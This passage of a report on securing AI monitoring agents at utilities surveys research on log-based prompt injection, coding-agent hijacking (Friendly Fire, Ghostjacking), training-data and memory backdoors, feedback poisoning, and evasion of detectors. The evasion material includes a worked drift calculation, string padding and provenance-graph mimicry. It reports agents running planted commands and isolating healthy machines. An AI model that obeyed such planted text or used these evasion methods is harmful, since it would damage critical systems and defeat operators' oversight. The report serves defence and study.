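|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
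| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing trials with harmless and malicious records helps show which dangerous commands the attack caused. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with malicious ones, so some of them may have had nothing to do with the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with malicious records and in none with harmless ones. It never copied a planted command, which suggests that the planted text influenced it indirectly.

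Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 72% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 80%, but recognising an attack did not always prevent a harmful action. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a suspicious command and removed the attacker's web address from it, but still issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Text that fitted the setting worked better, as in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o followed an obvious fake override in none of five trials, but followed a command that cited an invented company procedure in all five. Devstral's stated reason for one of its commands was that the logs documented the solution.

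Adding one sentence telling the models not to carry out fixes was a large improvement. It reduced the rate to 2% or less for every model except Llama, although the models could still issue commands. Telling models to execute fixes directly had mixed effects in tests with the six records designed to run an attacker's code. GPT-4o issued the dangerous command in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model issued it under any of the instructions.

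A low success rate gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the 8.8% success rate measured for Opus 4.6 would give an attacker a 90% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. Sonnet 4.6's zero successes in 160 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, which would give an even chance within 30 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because text that a model resists once will often fail again. The attacker would therefore need to vary the text, and every failed attempt would leave evidence for defenders to find.

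Shah's test agent accepted any command, so he describes the results as an upper bound for production agents with narrower tools. He did not test any production agents. He also wrote all the records himself and used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous.

### Code that an agent examines and then runs

A monitoring agent may also have to inspect a program, such as the contractor's latest update before the water utility installs it. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation that opposes rushing AI agents into critical infrastructure, published Friendly Fire, an attack on this kind of inspection. It targeted two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5).

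Both agents ran in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands it considers safe and a person decides on the rest. The researchers added files to a copy of a real open-source library and asked the agents to test its security. One of the library's documents recommended a script as a security check. The script referred to well-known testing tools but also launched a malicious program. Another file contained harmless source code that appeared to belong to that program.

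The agents ran the malicious program as part of the review. As in the experiments with logs, the attacker had not openly ordered them to do anything harmful, and the recommended step seemed to help with the task. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran it.

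The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully many times but give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is or which model resists it best. Their demonstration also ends once the program runs. They did not try to escape a sandbox or spread to other machines, although they argue that an attacker could.

The institute says it informed both companies of the attack even though their policies for reporting security flaws do not cover it. Neither the institute's account nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a reply from either company.

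The institute recommends that organisations with safety-critical operations not let an agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that this does not rule out using AI for defence. He blames set-ups that combine untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process, and recommends separating them. By either recommendation, the water utility should not let the agent that reads its website's logs also run programs on the engineering workstation.

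Earlier work had used other security agents to attack their users. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attacked an AI penetration-testing agent, which probes systems for weaknesses with the owner's permission. A malicious web server returned text that could lead the agent to run commands on the tester's machine.

### Tests on companies' own agents

The closest evidence from working organisations also concerns coding agents and comes from Tenet, a company that sells protection against rogue agents. In June 2026, Tenet demonstrated "Agentjacking", an attack that sends a fake bug report to Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations that exposed the identifiers needed to send reports to their Sentry accounts.

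Tenet's second attack, "Ghostjacking", is more directly relevant to monitoring. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that when a firewall blocks a request, the planted text can still reach the agent through the log or alert that records it. The attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in a set-up that the internet security company Cloudflare recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

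SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the agent reads the planted errors when a user asks it to review and fix them. A monitoring agent might read them without being asked, because its job includes investigating blocked requests. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and Tenet benefits if companies take the threat seriously.

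Other people have tried to make agents delete data and code. Shah describes how someone hid a prompt in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, to make the AI delete cloud storage and shut down servers. The AI Now Institute cites a case in which the maintainer of a software testing tool added an instruction for AI agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

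### Making the agent block or isolate healthy machines

Security agents often have a narrower set of actions than operations agents. A security agent might block a network address, isolate a machine or disable an account. Each action can stop an intruder, but does harm if the agent chooses the wrong target.

Attackers could exploit automatic responses long before language models existed. If the water utility locks any account after five wrong passwords, an outsider who knows the contractor's username can lock the contractor out. That attack affects only the account that receives the wrong passwords, whereas a language-model agent might also act on a machine that someone merely names in a log entry.

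Nguyen calls this kind of attack "actuator hijacking" and tested it on a deployed system in which a language model read logs and sent commands to a firewall. The attacker had no access to the security system and could only cause activity that a monitored machine would log. Without defences, the agent took a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, it blocked the network gateway, the device that connects the network to the outside. The test covered one installation and one model, which the abstract does not name. It shows that the attack is possible, but eight scenarios chosen by the researcher are not enough to establish how often it would work elsewhere.

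The damage depends heavily on the target. Addington gives the example of a security operations center (SOC) agent that isolates a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network. That one mistake could lock out every employee, including those who would have to reverse it.

Agents may also isolate healthy machines with little persuasion. In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), four models each handled 40 simulated incidents that began with a phishing e-mail and ended with an attempted data theft. The agent could search logs, read e-mails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts. Each incident lasted up to 15 steps, and the simulated attacker kept advancing unless the agent stopped it.

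| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Incidents where the agent used details from a context-specific injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 | 15% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 | 15% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained something harmless as well. Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made a mistake in fewer incidents. However, Sonnet 4.5 avoided mistakes mainly by acting less often. Among the incidents in which each model acted, Sonnet 4.5 made a wrong containment in 72%, compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 83% for GPT-5.2.

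Barnes ran no scenario without planted misleading text, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes the text caused. He counted an injection as successful if the agent's action included a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious orders succeeded in 0% to 7% of incidents, and text written to fit the situation succeeded in 15% to 25%. Wrong containment was much more common, at 45% to 82.5%. Many of the mistakes therefore probably came from haste, although planted text can influence an agent even if the agent repeats none of its details.

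Depending on the model, the agents retrieved trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. An attacker might therefore be able to get a healthy machine isolated without any carefully worded text, just by creating suspicious activity near it. At the water utility, this could cut off the history server while the pumps are running.

The simulation covers only one type of intrusion. Its instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. Barnes did not test human analysts on the same incidents, so it is unclear whether people would have made fewer mistakes.

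### Whether the results apply to monitoring agents

Pasquini and colleagues argue, but did not test, that their attack would readily transfer to AI-driven SOCs because those systems work through the same steps. A security agent might be harder to deceive, since it has instructions to look for attackers and can take into account that some of its evidence comes from them. An operations agent looks for faults, so it is less likely to question a log entry that explains one.

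Nakajima's demonstrations show that an agent in a security role can still be hijacked. He used the same set-up as in his evidence-hiding tests, with an agent based on Qwen3-235B. The planted text included a request to open a file as part of the investigation. Further planted text led the agent to run the attacker's program with the higher privileges of Velociraptor, the evidence-collection tool.

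In another demonstration, the hijacked agent looked up which other machines Velociraptor could reach, then downloaded and ran a program on a Linux machine. An intruder could use the agent this way to move from one computer to another, a step that monitoring is meant to detect. Nakajima gives no success rates for these attacks, since his 800 measured trials covered only attacks that hide evidence. The agent also had administrator access in the demonstrations, although he notes that an investigator's more limited role is usually enough.

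Whether an attack carries over depends partly on what the monitoring agent can do.

| Evidence | Type of agent | What a monitoring agent would need for the attack to work |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, Shah | IT operations | Permission to install software, change settings or run commands, or a person who carries out its recommendations |
| AI Now Institute | Coding | Permission to run programs while it inspects them |
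| Nakajima | Security investigation | Powerful tools on the machines it investigates |
| Nguyen, Barnes | Security response | Permission to block, isolate or disable |

A monitoring agent without a command shell or permission to install software could not itself carry out most of the harmful fixes in the operations tests. Blocking and isolation are more relevant, because an operator who buys an agent for fast response will probably want it to take those actions. The evidence on attacks that trigger them is thinner, consisting of one small test on a deployed system and one simulation. The 90% success rate against operations agents is therefore a reason to take the technique seriously, but a poor estimate of how often an outsider could misdirect a monitoring agent.

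The published descriptions of these tests mention no PLCs or other industrial controllers. An outsider would struggle to put text directly into a controller's records, which contain few words and come from a part of the network that the website should not be able to reach. But an agent that defends both IT and OT reads the website's logs and may also have an account on the engineering workstation. A firewall between the two networks would block the outsider's own traffic, though the agent could carry out the outsider's request through a connection that the utility deliberately allowed.

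## Poisoning the data the agent learns from and remembers

Data poisoning can affect an agent's verdicts for months because the agent keeps using the corrupted training examples or notes, whereas a prompt injection affects only the analysis in which the agent reads it. The attacker may finish the poisoning long before the intrusion starts, so nobody has a reason to connect the two.

A monitoring agent can depend on at least six kinds of stored data, and different people can write to each.

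| Data | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that trains the language model | Anyone who publishes on the web, and contractors who write training examples | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The developer searches the training data for odd repeated strings |
| Labelled malware samples | Anyone who submits files to a shared threat feed | Until the vendor removes the samples and retrains the detector | Many unrelated harmless files share the same unusual features |
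| Record of normal behaviour at a site | Anyone whose activity the monitor measures | Until normal activity pulls the record back, or staff reset it | Staff compare the current record with an older, approved one |
| Threat reports the agent retrieves | Anyone who can publish in a source the agent searches | As long as the report stays in the library | Independent sources contradict the report |
| Notes on past incidents | The agent, using text from outsiders, and anyone with access to the store | Until staff delete the note and whatever the agent concluded from it | The agent reaches a different verdict when staff rerun a case without its notes |
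| Analysts' feedback | Analysts, intruders using their accounts and, indirectly, anyone who can set off alerts | Until staff withdraw the feedback and undo what the agent learned from it | The agent misses a staged attack that it used to catch |

### Backdoors in the language model

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In a monitoring agent, the trigger might be a rare string of characters that makes the model classify any record containing it as benign. An attacker could plant the backdoor during training and, a year later, put the string in the user-agent field of a web request that carries an exploit. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they would not contain the string. A filter for prompt injection might miss the string too, since it doesn't have to mean anything.

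Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and the larger models were trained on more text.

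Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. A security company does something comparable when it fine-tunes a general model on its own labelled alerts. To poison that data, an attacker would need access to it, for example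 through a contractor. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on whether attackers could get such access than on whether they could alter public web pages.

The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, so it is not an estimate for a security model. Gibberish is simple to learn, whereas a useful backdoor in a monitoring agent would have to produce a believable verdict, perhaps after several searches. The study leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. It did not test backdoors that make agents take harmful actions, or whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training before release. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. All these models are small or old by the standards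 of 2026.

Even the gibberish backdoor could matter to the electricity company, because a model that produces nonsense whenever a log contains the trigger gives no usable verdict on that log. The company's software would have to handle the nonsense as safely as it would a refusal.

### Labelled malware samples

Malware detectors learn from large collections of labelled programs, many of which come from feeds that accept files from the public. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi and Meyer, 2020) showed how an attacker could plant a backdoor through such a feed without controlling the labels.

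The attacker first gives harmless programs the same unusual combination of features, which acts as a watermark. The feed correctly labels these programs as harmless, and a detector that trains on them can learn to treat the watermark as strong evidence that a file is safe. The attacker later adds the watermark to malware to get it past the detector. The attacker chooses the features using techniques that developers normally use to explain a model's decisions, which show which features most influence the verdict.

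The attack worked against several kinds of model and on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The researchers also built a tool that adds the watermark to a Windows program without breaking it. Defences were least effective when the poisoned files resembled ordinary ones.

A later paper, *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), describes a more selective backdoor, which protects only one author's malware because that author gains nothing by protecting other people's. If a vendor adds the watermark to other malware, the detector will still catch it, and the vendor may conclude that the watermark is harmless.

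The water utility cannot inspect its vendor's training data. It would probably learn of a poisoned detector only from the vendor or after an infection. Every other customer with the same detector would miss the same attacks.

### Slow drift in the record of normal behaviour

A detector that learns what is normal at a site usually has to keep learning, because pumps age and staff change their habits. An attacker can exploit this by altering the site's activity so gradually that the detector accepts each change as normal.

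Suppose a monitor at the water utility measures how much data the history server sends out in each hour, or window. It keeps a running mean *m* and updates it after each new measurement *x*:

*m*(new) = (1 − *a*)*m* + *ax*

Here *a* is the weight of the newest measurement. The monitor raises an alert when *x* is above *m* + 3*s*, where *s* is the usual standard deviation of the measurements and stays fixed. An intruder who immediately sends an amount 10*s* above the mean will set off an alert.

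The intruder instead keeps each measurement 2.9*s* above the current mean, just below the threshold. With *a* at 0.01, the mean rises by 0.01 × 2.9*s* = 0.029*s* per window, and the threshold rises with it. Once the mean has risen by 7*s*, the original 10*s* transfer no longer exceeds the threshold. This takes 7 ÷ 0.029, or about 242 windows. With hourly measurements, the intruder needs about ten days and never sets off an alert.

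The utility can stop the drift by storing the approved starting mean, *m*₀, and using it in one of two ways:

| Monitor | Result of the same attack |
|---|---|
| Moving mean only | The 10*s* transfer passes after about 242 windows |
| Moving mean, plus a fixed alert above *m*₀ + 3*s* | An alert in the fifth window |
| Moving mean that cannot move more than 1*s* from *m*₀ without approval | The mean stops rising after 35 windows, and the threshold never exceeds *m*₀ + 4*s* |

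The cap has to limit the total movement. If the monitor only limited the speed of the drift, for example to 0.005*s* per window, the attack would still succeed after 1,400 windows.

Many monitors also update *s*, which can make the attack much faster. Measurements near the threshold are further from the mean than usual, so they increase the estimated spread *s* and widen the monitor's limits. If the monitor uses the common update rule *s*²(new) = (1 − *a*)(*s*² + *a*(*x* − *m*)²) and the attacker keeps measurements 2.9 times the current *s* above the mean, the 10*s* transfer passes after about 30 windows instead of 242.

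The effect fades if the intruder stops. With *a* at 0.01, normal activity removes half of the drift in 69 windows. If the monitor also alerts on unusually low values, stopping would be risky for the intruder, because once the mean has risen by more than 3*s*, a return to the old normal level looks like an anomaly.

A fixed reference can cause false alarms when normal behaviour changes. If the utility approved its record of pump activity in January, the summer rise in water demand might set off an alert on every hot day. The utility could keep a separate reference for each season or have an engineer approve each change. The engineer would need to find a reason for the change, such as a heatwave or a new housing estate, because approving whatever the monitor has recently learned could make the attacker's drift permanent.

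### Threat reports that the agent retrieves

Many agents search a library of documents before they answer, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Typically, software converts the query and each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gives the model the few documents whose lists are closest to the query's. An attack succeeds only if the poisoned document ranks among those few and then changes the model's conclusion.

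Security teams use such libraries for threat intelligence, which includes reports on attackers' methods and lists of addresses and files linked to attackers. *AuthRank* (2025) warns that attackers can put false reports, altered lists and harmful repair advice into open feeds, and that the errors spread because many organisations share these feeds. A false report could say that an attacker's address belongs to a legitimate scanning service, so the water utility's agent ignores that address. Another could list the contractor's address as criminal, so the agent blocks the contractor.

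*AuthRank* proposes scoring the credibility of each source as a defence. A score should help against a new, unknown website, but it would help much less if an attacker compromised a trusted publisher.

The false document can work without containing any commands, so a filter that looks for commands may miss it, as with the false explanations in server logs. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker adds a single document of false statements so that the model repeats a chosen claim. Earlier attacks could add several documents for each question, which makes the search more likely to find one but also gives the defender more to notice.

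*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines how one poisoned write-up in a public source affects security agents, using 11 hacking-contest challenges, three families of leading models and 11 real software flaws. Security agents use such write-ups as instructions, so a false one can change what an agent does as well as what it writes. The results on the challenges may not carry over to a monitoring agent, because solving a hacking challenge is a different task from triage.

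Other attacks need more access. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) concerns a military system that retrieves rules from a library before it recommends a decision. The attacker can add rules to the library and knows which software converts them into numbers, but cannot change existing rules or see the operators' questions. The paper suggests an attacker could get this access through a compromised update, an untrustworthy operator or a supplier. Its defence checks retrieved rules before they reach the model that makes the decision. At the water utility, the company that supplies the agent's response instructions would have similar access.

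If staff discover a wrong answer, they can try to find the document that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that searches the library for the poisoned texts behind answers that users report as incorrect. The method also has to distinguish poisoning from the model's ordinary mistakes. It suits false alarms, because a blocked contractor will complain. It is less useful for missed attacks, which nobody reports until someone discovers the intrusion another way.

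### Notes on past incidents

An agent with long-term memory saves notes after one case and retrieves them in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the process with two steps. After session *t*, the agent updates its memory using the record of what happened:

*M*(*t*) = *U*(*M*(*t* − 1), *τ*(*t*))

Here *M* is the memory, *τ* is the record of the session, and *U* is how the memory software saves, merges or shortens that record. Before the next session, the software searches *M*(*t*) for notes relevant to the new task. The attacker in this benchmark controls only something the agent reads in one session, such as a document or message. That text becomes part of *τ*, so it can enter the memory and return in later sessions.

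At the water utility, an outsider could submit a leak report saying that the website starts a shell every Tuesday as part of a test. The agent reads the report while investigating a harmless alert and saves a note that shells are expected on Tuesdays. A month later, the outsider exploits the photograph upload on a Tuesday. The agent retrieves its note, which doesn't record that the claim came from a public form. If the agent closes the alert and saves that case too, it will have two notes that appear to support each other, and deleting the first will not remove the second.

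*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent has to store the false information, retrieve it for a relevant task, and then act on it. The overall success rate is therefore:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

If the three probabilities were 60%, 50% and 70%, the attack would succeed 21% of the time. If researchers planted the note themselves and reported only the 70%, the attack would look more than three times as effective. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the Hidden in Memory experiment, which measures storage and later use separately.

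The attacks in the survey also assume very different levels of access. In AgentPoison, from 2024, the attacker can write directly to the store. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker only sends the agent queries, as a user would. At the water utility, the first attacker would need to break into the server that holds the case library, and the second would need an employee's access to the agent.

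An outsider would have to rely on text that the agent reads through its tools, as in the leak-report example. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) studies this route and the loss of usefulness that defences cause. An agent that never saves anything from logs or forms cannot store an outsider's text from them, but it also retains little of what it could learn from earlier incidents.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory attack on two agents and found an average success rate of 50.46%. Attacks succeeded more often when an agent wrote to and read from its memory more readily. Existing defences against prompt injection covered only some of the attacks. One reason may be that these defences examine text when it arrives, whereas an agent retrieves stored notes, which look like its own work, without checking their origin.

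Some memory software blocks simple attacks by accident. *MemPoison* (2026) explains that many systems save only information that seems important and split unrelated statements into separate notes. This can discard the false statement or separate it from the trigger meant to retrieve it. *MemPoison* also presents an attack designed to survive this selection, so operators should not treat selective memory as a security control.

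These experiments use general-purpose agents, and a triage agent may save less text or use a stricter format. The utility could still make poisoning easier to notice by recording the source of every note. Staff could then find and delete all notes based on the leak form, including later notes that cite those notes.

### Analysts' feedback

Some agents learn from the analysts who review their verdicts. If an analyst marks an alert as harmless, the vendor may use the label in training, or the agent may close similar alerts in future. An intruder with an analyst's account could enter false labels, but an outsider may be able to get the same result through honest staff.

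For example, an outsider could upload a corrupted photograph to the water utility's website every night for a month. Each upload causes an error and triggers an alert, which the staff correctly mark as harmless. The agent may learn that upload errors at that hour are never important, and close the alert when the outsider later sends a real exploit that causes the same error. As in Severi and Meyer's attack on malware detectors, the attacker chooses the examples, and all of them are labeled correctly.

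The closest measured evidence concerns chatbots. Rando and Tramèr (2023), cited by Souly and colleagues, investigated backdoors planted through the human preference data that developers use to train a model's behaviour. A triage agent uses feedback differently, so the number of false labels an attacker would need to poison one is unknown.

The utility can limit the damage by making each exception narrow and temporary. An exception for failed uploads should not apply if the web server also starts a shell, and it could expire after 30 days unless someone renews it. The utility could also stage a harmless copy of a known attack every month to check whether the agent has learned to ignore it.

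### Defence agents that learn by trial and error

Some experimental agents learn to defend a network through reinforcement learning. They try actions in a simulated network, receive rewards for good results, and gradually learn which action to choose in each situation. Researchers have worried about poisoned training since at least 2018, when *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* explored such attacks and possible countermeasures. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) examined whether these agents could still find the best actions if an attacker tampered with their training.

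Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, planted a backdoor in an agent learning to defend a simulated network in CAGE-2, a test environment for automated cyber defence. The backdoor was meant to make the agent do nothing whenever it saw the trigger. The attacker must be able to change the stored training records of the agent's observations, actions and rewards.

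The attack selects moments when the agent did something useful and received a good result. It adds the trigger to the observation and changes the recorded action to "do nothing". The agent then learns that doing nothing works well whenever the trigger is present. The attack also alters records of mistakes so that other actions appear to fail when the trigger is present.

With 1% of the training steps poisoned, the defender did nothing in 93.21% of the situations that contained the trigger. With 0.5% poisoned, it did nothing in 30.61% of them. Two earlier attacks stayed below 6% under the same conditions, and a version of the new attack that left the recorded actions unchanged never exceeded 5%.

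The earlier attacks depend on extreme rewards. In one game where rewards normally fall between 0 and 1, they produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5, which a simple range check would catch. The newer attack keeps its rewards within the normal range, but it records actions that never took place in the simulation. A developer with a protected copy of the simulator's log could find these false actions by comparing the log with the training data.

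An attacker would need a supplier's access or would have to break into the developer's systems, so sending requests to the water utility's website would not be enough. Once the developer has shipped the agent, the backdoor would remain until someone retrained the agent on clean records.

An attacker could also take over part of the agent after deployment. Burbano's *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* formally analyses how an attacker who has partially compromised a defence agent could steer its responses. For example, an intruder who controlled one of the agent's log sources might make it defend the office computers while the real attack continued on the history server. The goal of the analysis is to identify which parts of an agent would give an attacker the most influence, so that defenders can protect those first. The steering would last only while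 the intruder controlled the compromised part.

An attacker may be able to defeat a weak defender without poisoning or compromising it. *Trident* (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan attacks against existing defence agents in simulated networks. In one of them, CyberWheel, the model eliminated more than 99% of the defender's reward. It learned to avoid decoys and change its priorities as the defender responded, without access to the defender's training data.

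## Adversarial inputs that evade learned detectors

Most monitoring agents start work when a detector raises an alert, so an attacker who evades the detector may never have to deceive the agent. The regional electricity company's detector passes 9.9 malicious events a day to its agent. If attackers disguised half of these so that they scored below the alert threshold, the agent would receive about five, and improving its judgement would not help it catch the rest.

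Searching without alerts is a weak substitute, as Chona and colleagues' tests on raw Windows logs showed. Random spot checks would be even less effective. If the company's agent read 1,000 of the 10 million daily events, it would have a 0.1% chance of picking at least one of the ten malicious ones.

An adversarial input manipulates the numbers that a trained detector calculates from a file, process records or sensor readings, whereas prompt injection relies on wording.

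### The attacker's problem

Suppose a detector scores each program with this formula and raises an alert above 2:

score = 2*a* + 1.5*b* − 0.5*c*

Here *a* is 1 if the program can read stored passwords, *b* is 1 if it can send data to an unknown address, and *c* counts features that are common in harmless software, such as help text. A password stealer with *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 scores 3.5. If its author adds four harmless features, the score falls to 1.5, but the program still steals passwords because it never uses the added features.

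*Phantomware* (2026) states the general problem. Let V(*m*) be the set of all variants of a malicious program *m* that still do its job, and let D(*x*) be 1 if the detector flags a file *x* and 0 otherwise. The attacker needs a variant *m*′ in V(*m*) for which D(*m*′) = 0, but such a variant may not exist.

Altering a program to evade a detector is harder than altering an image because the program must still work. An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a photograph without ruining it, but one wrong byte can crash a program. The detector also scores features extracted from the program, and an attacker who has calculated the ideal feature values usually cannot work backwards to a program that produces them. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. Attackers get around it by starting with code changes whose effects on the features they already know. For Android malware,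 the most established method is to take self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps and insert them into the malware.

An attacker can make larger changes to the unused parts of a program than to an image, because nobody looks at those parts, while a person may notice a heavily altered photograph.

### Malicious files

In 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber analysed Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They could study the product's engine and model in private. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they found that the model relied heavily on strings, the readable text in a file, and had a strong bias in favour of one game. They appended a selected list of strings to malicious files. This bypassed detection for all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and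 for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. At either rate, an unskilled attacker could find a bypass with little effort and without rewriting any malware.

Cylance released a fix three days after it learned of the flaw. The fix added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow other manipulations. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

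Text that a program never uses should matter less to a detector that runs the program and records what it does. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that classify a program by the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system. Earlier work altered the recorded sequence and tested only whether the detector accepted it, not whether a real program could produce it. Because real programs behave differently from one run to the next, one version of the attack runs the malware several times and plans its changes around the longest recording. The method succeeded in up to 99% of cases on working malware while keeping its functions intact, whether or not the attacker knew the detector's internals.

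*REPLICANT* trains software by reinforcement learning to choose which pieces of harmless code to transplant. Earlier methods solved this problem from scratch for each malicious program, so a reusable strategy could make each further program easier to disguise. The 2019 figures cover one version of one product, so they are a poor guide to antivirus software sold in 2026, but attackers' methods have clearly moved beyond padding a file with text.

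### Process activity

Intruders who use tools already on the machine may leave no malicious file to scan. Some detectors therefore turn the machine's records into a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is a recorded action, such as a process reading a file. The detector learns what harmless graphs look like and flags those that differ.

*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an intruder could evade five such detectors through mimicry, the imitation of normal activity. The intruder already controls a process on the machine and can read the machine's logs to learn what is normal there, but cannot alter or delete records. The intruder keeps every step of the original attack and only adds actions copied from harmless programs.

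A complete graph would connect all of these added actions to the point where the intruder broke in. But such graphs can have millions of edges, so the detectors cut them into small neighbourhoods and summarise the result as a fixed-length list of numbers. The intruder starts a short chain of extra processes and performs the harmless actions from the last one, so that the break-in falls outside their neighbourhood. If 100 of a graph's 1,000 fragments are suspicious, adding 9,000 harmless ones reduces the suspicious share of the summary from 10% to 1%.

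ProvDetector examines only the 20 rarest chains of events. Researchers found a harmless chain that was even rarer than the attack and repeated it until the attack was no longer among the 20.

All five detectors missed every altered attack. In a recording from a US defence research exercise, evasion required 80,000 extra edges against two of the detectors and 10,000 against ProvDetector, in each case less than 2% of the recorded activity. Of the more than 100 attack graphs in the sample, 100 are repetitions of one browser attack, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

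The researchers also ran the attack on a live machine, where a short script visited ordinary websites before the theft began. In one version, the intruder could not see which sites the victim normally used and had to guess popular ones. None of the three detectors in that test raised an alarm.

An intruder on the water utility's history server could likewise repeat the file reads of the nightly backup before stealing a password. This might hide the theft from a detector that scores the whole graph, but a rule that fires when a web server starts a shell would still fire, because that event is still in the log. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual machines, cites an analysis in which small changes to a command evaded many public detection rules.

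Newer detectors have done better against mimicry in their developers' tests. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on harmless graphs and altered copies of them, so that it learned to summarise both in the same way. They allowed only alterations that were possible on a real machine, which ruled out, for example, an edge between two network connections. Under five kinds of manipulation, the detector lost less than 10% on a standard measure of how well its scores separate attacks from harmless activity.

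*ProvAgent* (2026) is closer to the electricity company's arrangement, since its detector passes suspicious activity to a group of investigating agents. The detector learns what each kind of program normally does, so a hijacked browser looks suspicious if it starts to imitate a backup program. Detection remained stable when the developers ran the attack software that Goyal and colleagues had released.

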